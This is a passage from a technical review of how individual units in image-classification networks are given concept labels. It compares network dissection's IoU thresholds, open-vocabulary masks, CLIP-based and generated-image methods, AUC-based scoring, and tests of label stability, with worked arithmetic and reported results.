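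The human and open-vocabulary versions often gave different labels, even though they used the same images and the same list of names. They shared 86% of their labels in the weakest range but only 56% in the strongest. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what was probably the same kind of object. Others were errors, such as the model often labelling vertical tanks as arcade machines. In some cases, the labels from both versions seemed to reflect a pattern that the vocabulary had no name for. For example, the formula combining "cradle" and "fire escape" seemed to describe vertical rails. La Rosa and Gilpin note that segmentation models are still poor at outlining patterns, even when a user can name them.

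This comparison isolates the effect of the masks, which Ramaswamy and colleagues' study could not do. With the same photographs and list of names, a new set of masks changed nearly half of the labels for the strongest activations.

The second test used a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species. Its bird photographs had no suitable human masks, so the human version had to use ADE20k. Some units got labels such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with an IoU of 0.22, although the bird photographs contain no pool tables or cars. Both scores are high by the standards of network dissection, so a high IoU does not show that the probe images suit the network.

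La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate the formulas from 1 to 5. A concept was "aligned" if it appeared in at least some of the highlighted regions, "precise" if it was neither too broad nor too narrow, and "relevant" if it seemed useful for the network's task.

| Network | Masks | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes | closed vocabulary | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
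| Scenes | open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | human, from ADE20k | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | closed vocabulary | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The closed vocabulary scored highest on alignment for the bird network because it included the label "bird", which is hard to dispute but useless for telling species apart. The open vocabulary scored high on relevance partly because the researchers had built its list around species, colours and body parts.

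A user can also add missing concepts to the list after seeing a poor label. One unit in the scene classifier seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, but ADE20k has no label for either, so the search returned "trade name". When La Rosa and Gilpin added the two concepts, the new formula included them and its IoU rose. Some rise is expected whenever the search has more concepts to choose from, so the match between the new concepts and the images is better evidence that the label improved.

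The model labels each pixel with the most likely concept on its list, so a new concept takes its pixels from the old ones. The model labels a pixel even when nothing on the list fits, which may be why it labelled a tank as an arcade machine.

### From word lists to free text

Other methods do not use the masks. MILAN, from 2022, was an early attempt to replace the fixed list with free text. It trained a captioning network on human-written descriptions and used the network to describe new units. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that MILAN's descriptions were often too specific to capture a broad concept. CLIP-Dissect, also from 2022, needs no human descriptions, but it can only choose from a list of words.

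LINE, Zaigrajew and colleagues' method for testing a language model's proposals on generated pictures, starts with ImageNet class names but can add concepts outside that list. For each unit, it makes a scoreboard of ten classes, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. LINE gives the language model the scoreboard before each proposal, then adds the new concept with a score, which is the unit's average activation on five generated pictures. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three highest-scoring concepts, and LINE scores that too.

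For one unit, the early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the winner was "weightlifting". The language model supplied the winning label for 25% of units on average, so the original list lacked the best label LINE could find for those units. The original list still matters, though. For a feature related to graduation clothes, the ImageNet names on the scoreboard were unrelated to the subject, and LINE never found the concept.

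A longer list of concepts doesn't always produce better labels. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran CLIP-Dissect with Broden's concepts and then with 3,000 common words. They generated pictures of each unit's label and measured how often these pictures drove the unit's activation into its top 1%. The longer list raised this rate from 55.2% to 57.9% for an ImageNet network but lowered it from 58.3% to 56.9% for a scene network.

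### What the strongest images have in common

Images that strongly activate a unit often share more than one thing. A unit that detects spider webs will have spiders in many of its top images, and a method that looks only at those images may call it a spider unit. To avoid this, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) pairs each strongly activating image with a similar one that activates the unit less than average. If the second image has a spider but no web, the spider can't be what strongly activates the unit.

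CLIP represents images and text as vectors of length 1, so the comparison becomes a subtraction. If p is the vector for the activating image and q is the vector for its partner, the adjusted vector is

$$v = p - \gamma \, (p \cdot q) \, q$$

γ sets how much of the shared content to remove, from none at 0 to all at 1. Suppose the first number in a vector stands for "web" and the second for "spider". The activating image has the vector p = (0.6, 0.8), and its partner has q = (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "spider" fits better, by 0.8 to 0.6. Since p · q is 0.8, full subtraction leaves (0.6, 0), and setting γ to 0.5 leaves (0.6, 0.4). "Web" fits better in both cases. The method averages the adjusted vectors from 30 pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the label closest to the average.

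In the experiments, this subtraction corrected the label of a sparse autoencoder feature from "spider" to "spider web", but it could also remove too much. The partners for an elephant feature showed other animals in the same surroundings, so subtracting them removed most of the information that the pictures showed animals, and the label became "elephant tree", a plant. Halving the amount subtracted restored an elephant label.

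Bouanani and colleagues tested labels by generating pictures of them and measuring the unit's average activation as a share of its maximum. They also had a vision-language model look at both sets of images and suggest extra candidates. These are the results for 200 units in a ResNet-50:

| Method | ImageNet class names only | With suggested labels added |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 28.2% | 34.1% |
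| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1% | 38.9% |
| Contrastive semantic projection | 34.4% | 41.2% |

For this network, giving any method better candidates improved its results about as much as switching to the best method did. Together with Ji and colleagues' result, this suggests that a few words written for a particular unit help more than thousands of general ones. The gains from extra candidates were smaller in some of the other networks. The weighted sums of Oikarinen and Weng still correlated best with activations over a whole set of real images.

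In a test on skin photographs, activating images and their partners were so alike (average similarity 0.96) that full subtraction also removed much of the useful content. With the suggested labels added, full subtraction reached a correlation of 0.216, lower than CLIP-Dissect's 0.229, while half subtraction reached 0.253.

### Testing a label with generated pictures

Ji and colleagues' method, SIEVE, tests candidate labels as part of the labelling. It first leaves out units whose strong activations don't stand out clearly from their typical ones. For each remaining unit, it takes the 20 most activating images, crops them to the active region and groups similar crops, so that a polysemantic unit can get several labels. It uses CLIP to propose two concepts for each group, then generates images of each concept and discards concepts whose images activate the unit too rarely. For one unit, 98%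 of the images generated for "curly dense coat" produced an activation in the unit's top 1%, compared with only 26% for "small round beards".

On an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the average rate was 86.3% for SIEVE, 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect and 45.0% for network dissection. These figures are not comparable, because SIEVE discards every concept below its initial average and then recalculates the average. If four concepts have rates of 20%, 40%, 90% and 90%, the average is 60%. Discarding the two below 60% raises the average to 90%, though no label has improved. Without this step, SIEVE's rate was 72.9%. That is still higher than the others, but it also benefits from leaving out difficult units. Discarding doubtful labels is sensible if the aim is a shorter list that people can trust, but a fair comparison would let the other methods discard theirs too.

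Generated images also reflect the biases of the image generator. LINE and the benchmark behind its high AUC scores use the same generator, so a label can score well because it suits that generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to a different generator, its benchmark scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. The two versions did equally well on real photographs. LINE's labels had the highest average correlation with activations on those photographs, but it was only 0.047, compared with 0.041 for the next-best method.

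All these methods also rely on a model trained to connect pictures with words. If CLIP can't distinguish two textures, a method that uses CLIP can't give them different labels, and a generator that has never learned a concept can't be used to test it. Ji and colleagues found lower rates for a network trained on satellite images than for a scene network, 75.5% against 84.4% for SIEVE and 43.2% against 56.9% for CLIP-Dissect. The generated pictures differed from real satellite images in viewpoint and texture, so some of the failed labels may have been correct.

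## How thresholds and scoring formulas shape the result

Network dissection uses two cut-offs. A unit counts as active at the 0.5% of positions where its activation is highest, and it counts as a detector if its IoU with a concept is above 0.04. Different cut-offs, or a formula other than IoU, would give some units another label and leave others with none.

### What an IoU of 0.04 means

The IoU formula limits the score a unit can get, whatever the unit responds to. The limits below are simple arithmetic on that formula rather than published results. Suppose a unit is active on a share a of all pixels and a concept covers a share p. Their overlap can't exceed the smaller share, and their union can't be less than the larger one, so

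$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(a, p)}{\max(a, p)}$$

If a unit is active on 0.5% of pixels (a = 0.005), a concept that covers more than 12.5% of pixels cannot reach an IoU of 0.04, even if every active pixel shows it. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of pixels can't reach it either. If the unit's activity is independent of a concept that covers a fraction p of pixels, the expected overlap is ap, which gives an IoU of about ap/(a + p − ap). A unit that scores exactly 0.04 has an overlap of 0.04(a + p)/1.04. The table applies these formulas to concepts of different sizes.

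| Pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Active pixels on the concept, at IoU 0.04 | Concept pixels where the unit is active, at IoU 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 4.2% | 42% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.0025 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0048 | 81% | 4.0% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.0048 | 100% | 4.0% |

The passing score of 0.04 is well above chance. For a concept that covers 5% of pixels, a unit that just passes has 42% of its active pixels on the concept, more than eight times the share expected by chance. But the unit is inactive on about 96% of the concept's pixels, so the score is not evidence that the unit responds to the concept wherever it appears.

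The cut-off is also much stricter for some concepts. To pass, a unit needs only 7.7% of its active pixels to fall on a concept that covers 0.5% of the image area, but 81% for a concept that covers 10%. The chance scores are averages for a single concept, but network dissection keeps each unit's best score across 1,197 concepts, so luck alone will produce somewhat higher scores.

Restricting the sums to images with labels in the concept's category can change a, the share of pixels where a unit is active. Texture pictures make up roughly a tenth of Broden. A unit active only in those pictures would be active on about 5% of their pixels, which raises the highest possible IoU for a texture that covers 12.5% of them from 0.04 to 0.4. The restriction doesn't change a for colours because every image has colour labels, so a colour that covers much more than 12.5% of Broden can never become a unit's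 label.

The 2020 study of a VGG-16 scene classifier kept the cut-off of 0.04 but counted each unit as active at 1% of positions. This doubles the maximum size of a concept that can pass, to 25% of pixels. For a concept that covers 5% of pixels, a unit needs 23% of its active pixels on the concept to pass, instead of 42%. The size limit disappears if researchers fit the activation threshold to each concept, as the first GAN study did. It also changes for the weaker activation ranges that some logical formulas describe, since these cover more pixels.

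### What stable rankings show

Bau and colleagues report that the rankings stay stable under other IoU cut-offs. This supports comparisons such as "ResNet has more unique detectors than AlexNet", but not any particular count, because the share of a layer's units classed as "interpretable" depends on the cut-off.

Thresholds also do not make the labels of individual units reliable. A threshold of 0.05 would remove the labels of the ResNet-18 units for "bullring" (0.049) and "red" (0.045), although the "red" label seems right.

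The comparison also varied only the IoU cut-off. If one network's units follow common colours and another's follow objects of moderate size, the activation threshold lowers the first network's scores at every cut-off. The networks' ranking could then stay the same across cut-offs and still be partly a product of the method. Testing this would require changing the activation threshold or the scoring formula as well.

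### Different measures, same units

Gale and colleagues applied several measures to the same AlexNet units, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. One was the share of the most common class among the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly. Another was class selectivity, as Morcos and colleagues defined it. The strictest was the share of a class's images that activated the unit more than any image outside the class did.

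In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had more than 90% of their most strongly activating images in one class. On the strictest measure, the best unit in any layer was a Monarch butterfly unit, which scored 8%. Its class selectivity was 0.90, and 97% of the images that activated it most strongly showed Monarchs. It scored 8% on the strictest measure because at least one picture of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch pictures did.

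Selectivity can be misleading because it depends on averages. A unit that is active on only one image has a selectivity of 1, even though it doesn't respond to any other image of that class. The hidden unit with the highest selectivity, 0.94, had only 11 images of its class among the 100 that activated it most strongly. Across units, selectivity had a correlation of just 0.38 with the share of the strongest images that belonged to the unit's class.

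To measure false alarms, Gale and colleagues chose the threshold for each unit that maximised informedness, which is the share of the class's images above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. The best unit, also for Monarchs, scored 0.91. They report that more than 99% of the images above its threshold showed something other than Monarchs, and that this share of false alarms was at least 96% for every unit.

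The first figure seems slightly too high. With an informedness of 0.91, at most 9% of the other images can be above the threshold. That is about 65,000 images, compared with 1,241 Monarchs, so at most 98% of the images above the threshold are false alarms. Much of this high rate is due to the rarity of Monarchs, as with the butterfly unit in the first section. Even a unit that responded to every Monarch would have to stay below its threshold on 99.8% of the other images for half of the images above it to be Monarchs.

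Gale and colleagues also examined units that network dissection had labelled "bus". They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 of buses, and counted the bus photographs among the 100 images that activated each unit most strongly. For each network, the table compares the unit with the highest IoU and the unit with the most bus photographs in its top 100.

| Network | Highest IoU | Buses in that unit's top 100 | Most buses in any unit's top 100 | That unit's IoU |
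|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, trained on objects | 0.11 | 0 | 58 | 0.08 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on scenes | 0.17 | 27 | 41 | 0.11 |
| VGG-16, trained on scenes | 0.15 | 45 | 53 | 0.15 |

On average, buses activated the first unit about three times as strongly as other photographs did (72.5 against 22.8), yet none of its 100 strongest images was a bus. IoU doesn't reveal this because it treats every activation above the threshold alike. Part of the disagreement may come from the different image sets. The IoU scores come from Broden, and ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a bus in the background of a picture labeled as another class counts as a false alarm.

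Gale and colleagues got a different result again when they used people's judgements. They showed volunteers synthetic images generated to activate a unit strongly and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the viewers said yes for only 4.3% of conv5 units. But only 59.3% of the output units met this threshold, even though the network was trained to use each of them for a single class, so the test misses many units that have a clear meaning.

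Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, but they acknowledge that this depends on what "detector" means. One standard they consider reasonable is a threshold that includes most of the class and lets in fewer false alarms than hits. The units they tested fall well short of that standard, although many clearly favour a class.

### Testing the measures themselves

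If measures disagree, researchers need a way to choose between them. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 measures, drawn from earlier studies and standard statistics, into a common framework called NeuronEval. It represents each unit as a list of its activations, one per input, and each label as a list showing which inputs fit it. Each measure is a formula that compares the two lists. An input can be an image, a pixel or a word, so the framework covers both network dissection and methods for language models.

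Two other measures can be applied to the invented pet unit from the first section, which is active on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The correlation between the unit's activity and the label is 1 for "pet", 0.71 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". The AUC is the chance that a picture that fits the label activates the unit more than one that doesn't, counting ties as half. It is 1 for "pet", 0.88 for "dog" and 0.80 for "cat". Neither measure can score "animal", because all six pictures show animals and both measures need some that don't.

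IoU, correlation and AUC all pick "pet" here, but AUC becomes unreliable when a concept is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues test for this by damaging a correct label in two ways. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the inputs that fit the label, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until twice as many fit, which makes the label too broad. A good measure's score should fall by at least 0.001 in both tests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

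Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 10 pet pictures in a collection of 10,000. Every measure below gives the correct label a score of 1. The second and third columns show this invented unit's scores after each change. The last two columns show the percentage of real units and linear classifiers whose scores fell in the experiments, averaged over several vision and language settings.

| Measure | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels |
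|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active inputs that fit the label | 0.50 | 1 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Share of fitting inputs where the unit is active | 1 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| AUC, using activity to predict the label | 0.9998 | 0.75 | 52.8% | 100% |
| AUC, using the label to predict activity | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95.0% | 59.2% |
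| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 23.8% | 70.4% |

The first share (the paper's "recall") fails the extra-labels test, and the second (its "precision") fails the missing-labels test. AUC fails one test or the other, depending on whether activity is used to predict the label or the label to predict activity. When activity is used to predict the label, the score barely changes after five pets lose their labels, because they are grouped with 9,990 pictures without pets. Accuracy fails both tests because nearly all the pictures are inactive and unlabelled in both.

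Only five measures passed both tests: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which ranks labels in the same order as IoU) and AUPRC, which is similar to AUC but works better for rare concepts. Correlation failed when the researchers calculated it on a sample in which half the inputs were among those that activated the unit most strongly, a common shortcut in work on language models.

Passing these tests supports network dissection's choice of IoU, but it is a minimum requirement. The tests compare a correct label with a damaged version of it. They don't check whether an IoU of 0.04 means the same for common and rare concepts, and the arithmetic above shows that it doesn't.

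In a second comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose correct label they knew, such as the output units of a classifier. They measured how reliably each formula scored correct pairs of unit and label above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation did best at 0.88. IoU scored 0.81, and the second share in the table scored 0.80 despite failing a test. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that IoU loses information by reducing activations to active or inactive, and that no single threshold suits every unit. IoU got this score despite an advantage over the version in network dissection, because they chose its threshold on a separate set of units instead of fixing it in advance.

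### Choosing labels by AUC

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, raised the concern that small positive IoU scores may be due to chance. Their method, INVERT, chooses the label with the highest AUC instead:

$$\text{AUC}(f, c) = \frac{\text{pairs in which the image with } c \text{ activates } f \text{ more}}{\text{all pairs of one image with } c \text{ and one without}}$$

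Suppose a unit's activations are 9 and 4 on two images with the concept and 6, 2 and 1 on three without it. The 9 is higher than all three of the others, and the 4 is higher than two of them. The image with the concept therefore has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. INVERT requires only one value per image, normally the average of the activation map, and a label for whether the image shows the concept, so it works without masks and on units that have no activation map. It can also search for logical formulas.

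The Mann–Whitney test is the standard significance test for AUC. It gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the concept had no effect on the unit's activation. For one unit in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had p-values below 0.005.

Even a weak match between a unit and a label can be statistically significant. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of each class among 50,000, so an AUC of about 0.58 is significant at the usual 5% level. The test is also meant for a label chosen in advance, but INVERT picks the best of 1,473 classes and broader categories. About 74 of them would pass by chance even if the unit responded to none of them.

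A label can score high even when a better one exists outside the vocabulary. INVERT first labelled one ResNet-18 unit "African chameleon". When Bykov and colleagues added pictures with Chinese and Latin watermarks, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

Bykov and colleagues also compared the labels that maximise IoU with those that maximise AUC, using networks trained on scenes. These are the average scores across all units in a layer:

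| Layer | Best label by IoU: IoU | Best label by IoU: AUC | Best label by AUC: IoU | Best label by AUC: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, last block | 0.058 | 0.84 | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-18, previous block | 0.012 | 0.55 | 0.0007 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet-161, last layer | 0.036 | 0.74 | 0.0016 | 0.89 |

The labels with the best AUC have an average IoU far below 0.04, so most of them would not count as detectors in network dissection. In the second row, the labels with the best IoU have an AUC close to 0.5, the value expected by chance.

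Some of INVERT's advantage on AUC probably comes from narrow labels, since it uses the direction of AUC that failed the missing-labels test. Bykov and colleagues noticed that labels naming a single small class usually scored highest, so they added an option to require that a label apply to a minimum share of images. For one ResNet-18 unit, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" applied to 0.3% of images and scored 0.96. A broader formula for public transport and motor vehicles, with some exceptions, applied to 1.6% and scored 0.82. AUC alone can't show which formula describes the unit better.

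The correct labels of output units are known. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT labeled 73% to 87% of these units correctly, compared with 19% to 20% for network dissection. But each of these classifier units produces one value for the whole image, which network dissection had to compare with masks made from boxes around objects. On two segmentation networks, whose output units produce maps, the methods were almost level, at 98.8% against 95.1% for one network and 95.2% each for the other. The large gap on the classifiers is therefore better evidence about where network dissection applies than about IoU.

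### Ranking methods with generated images

A free-text label may have no labelled photographs to test it on. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates pictures of what the label describes and compares the unit's activations on them with those on a control set of real photographs. It uses two scores: AUC, and the difference between the two average activations divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the control photographs.

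In a check of the procedure on output units from four ImageNet networks, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. In a comparison of labelling methods on 50 randomly chosen units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks, the two best methods were INVERT, limited to single concepts, and CLIP-Dissect.

| Network | INVERT, AUC | CLIP-Dissect, AUC | INVERT, difference | CLIP-Dissect, difference |
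|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, objects | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| ResNet-50, objects | 0.96 | 0.95 | 4.62 | 4.98 |
| Vision transformer, objects | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| DINO, self-supervised transformer | 0.73 | 0.95 | 2.70 | 4.59 |
| DenseNet-161, scenes | 0.85 | 0.82 | 2.21 | 2.52 |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 0.94 | 0.92 | 3.54 | 3.73 |

INVERT is ahead on four networks and tied on one when the methods are scored by AUC, but CLIP-Dissect is ahead on five when they are scored by the difference in activation. The choice of formula therefore decides which method wins, though most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between units. Kopf and colleagues note that INVERT may have an advantage on AUC because it uses AUC to choose its labels.

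MILAN, the captioning method, came last on both scores for every network, with an average AUC between 0.44 and 0.65. It often produced vague descriptions such as "white areas", which are hard to turn into a picture, so its low scores may reflect the image generator as well as the labels. Another method, FALCON, also scored close to chance in a separate test on the layers of a ResNet-18.

Both CoSy scores fail the missing-labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues. If a unit responds to all pets, pictures of black cats will activate it about as strongly as pictures of pets in general, so "black cat" can score as well as "pet". This problem is hard to avoid with generated images, because they show only what the label covers. The AUC scores that Zaigrajew and colleagues report for LINE have the same problem. A high score shows that the label fits at least part of what the unit responds to.

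### Guarantees and resampled images

Even with a fixed formula, a label depends on which images happen to be in the probe dataset. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, from December 2025, sets statistical limits on this effect. Its first guarantee concerns the gap between a concept's measured score and its true score, meaning the score over the whole population of images that the probe images came from. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than r for any concept on the list. For IoU,

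$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here |C| is the number of concepts, and n is the number of images in which the unit is active or the concept is present. The chosen label's true score is then at most 2r below that of the best label on the list.

The guarantee assumes that the list of concepts is finite and that the probe images are drawn independently from the population of interest. The first assumption is easy to meet, but the second is harder for a merged collection such as Broden. The guarantee also doesn't cover photographs of a different kind from the probe images. A label counts as "faithful" here if its true score is high, whether or not the network uses the unit for the concept.

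The limits are wide compared with typical IoU scores. With Broden's 1,197 concepts and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 3,400 relevant images to reduce r to 0.04, and about 54,000 to reduce it to 0.01. Real errors are usually smaller, because the formula allows for the worst case. Counting pixels instead of images wouldn't solve the problem, since neighbouring pixels aren't independent.

AUC needs far more images when a concept is rare. For a concept that appears in one image in 1,000, the limit for AUC requires about 1,000 times as many images as the limit for accuracy. Accuracy settled fastest in the paper's simulations but failed both of the tests above, so a precise measure isn't necessarily useful for choosing a label.

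The second part of the paper tests how stable the labels are by resampling the probe dataset 100 times. Each resample draws as many images as the original dataset contains, with replacement, so it repeats some images and leaves out about 37% of the originals. The labelling method runs on each resample, and the most frequent labels then form a set large enough to account for, say, 95 of the 100 runs.

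A theorem gives a minimum probability that this set contains the right label. It assumes that the right label is on the list and that its true score beats every other label's by a fixed margin. Even if all 63,305 images in Broden counted as relevant, the formula would require a margin of about 0.018 to keep the chance of error in a single run below 5%, so the theorem offers no useful assurance for a unit whose two best labels score 0.060 and 0.058. The proof also assumes that the runs are independent, although they all draw on the same images and share any peculiarities of that collection.

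The resampling results are informative without the theorem. They show how often a unit's most frequent label came first, and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the runs, averaged over units:

| Network | Network dissection: most frequent label | Network dissection: labels needed | CLIP-Dissect: most frequent label | CLIP-Dissect: labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
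| Vision transformer | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

Network dissection gave ResNet-50 units their most frequent label in about four-fifths of runs. For ConvNeXt, the share was less than three in ten, so a single run is weak evidence of what a typical unit responds to. Labels would vary this way if several had nearly equal scores or if the scores depended on a few images.

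These figures probably understate how much labels would change with a new probe dataset, because resampling keeps the same kinds of photographs and the same vocabulary. Still, for CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 resamples added only about 30% to the running time, because the network had to process each image just once.
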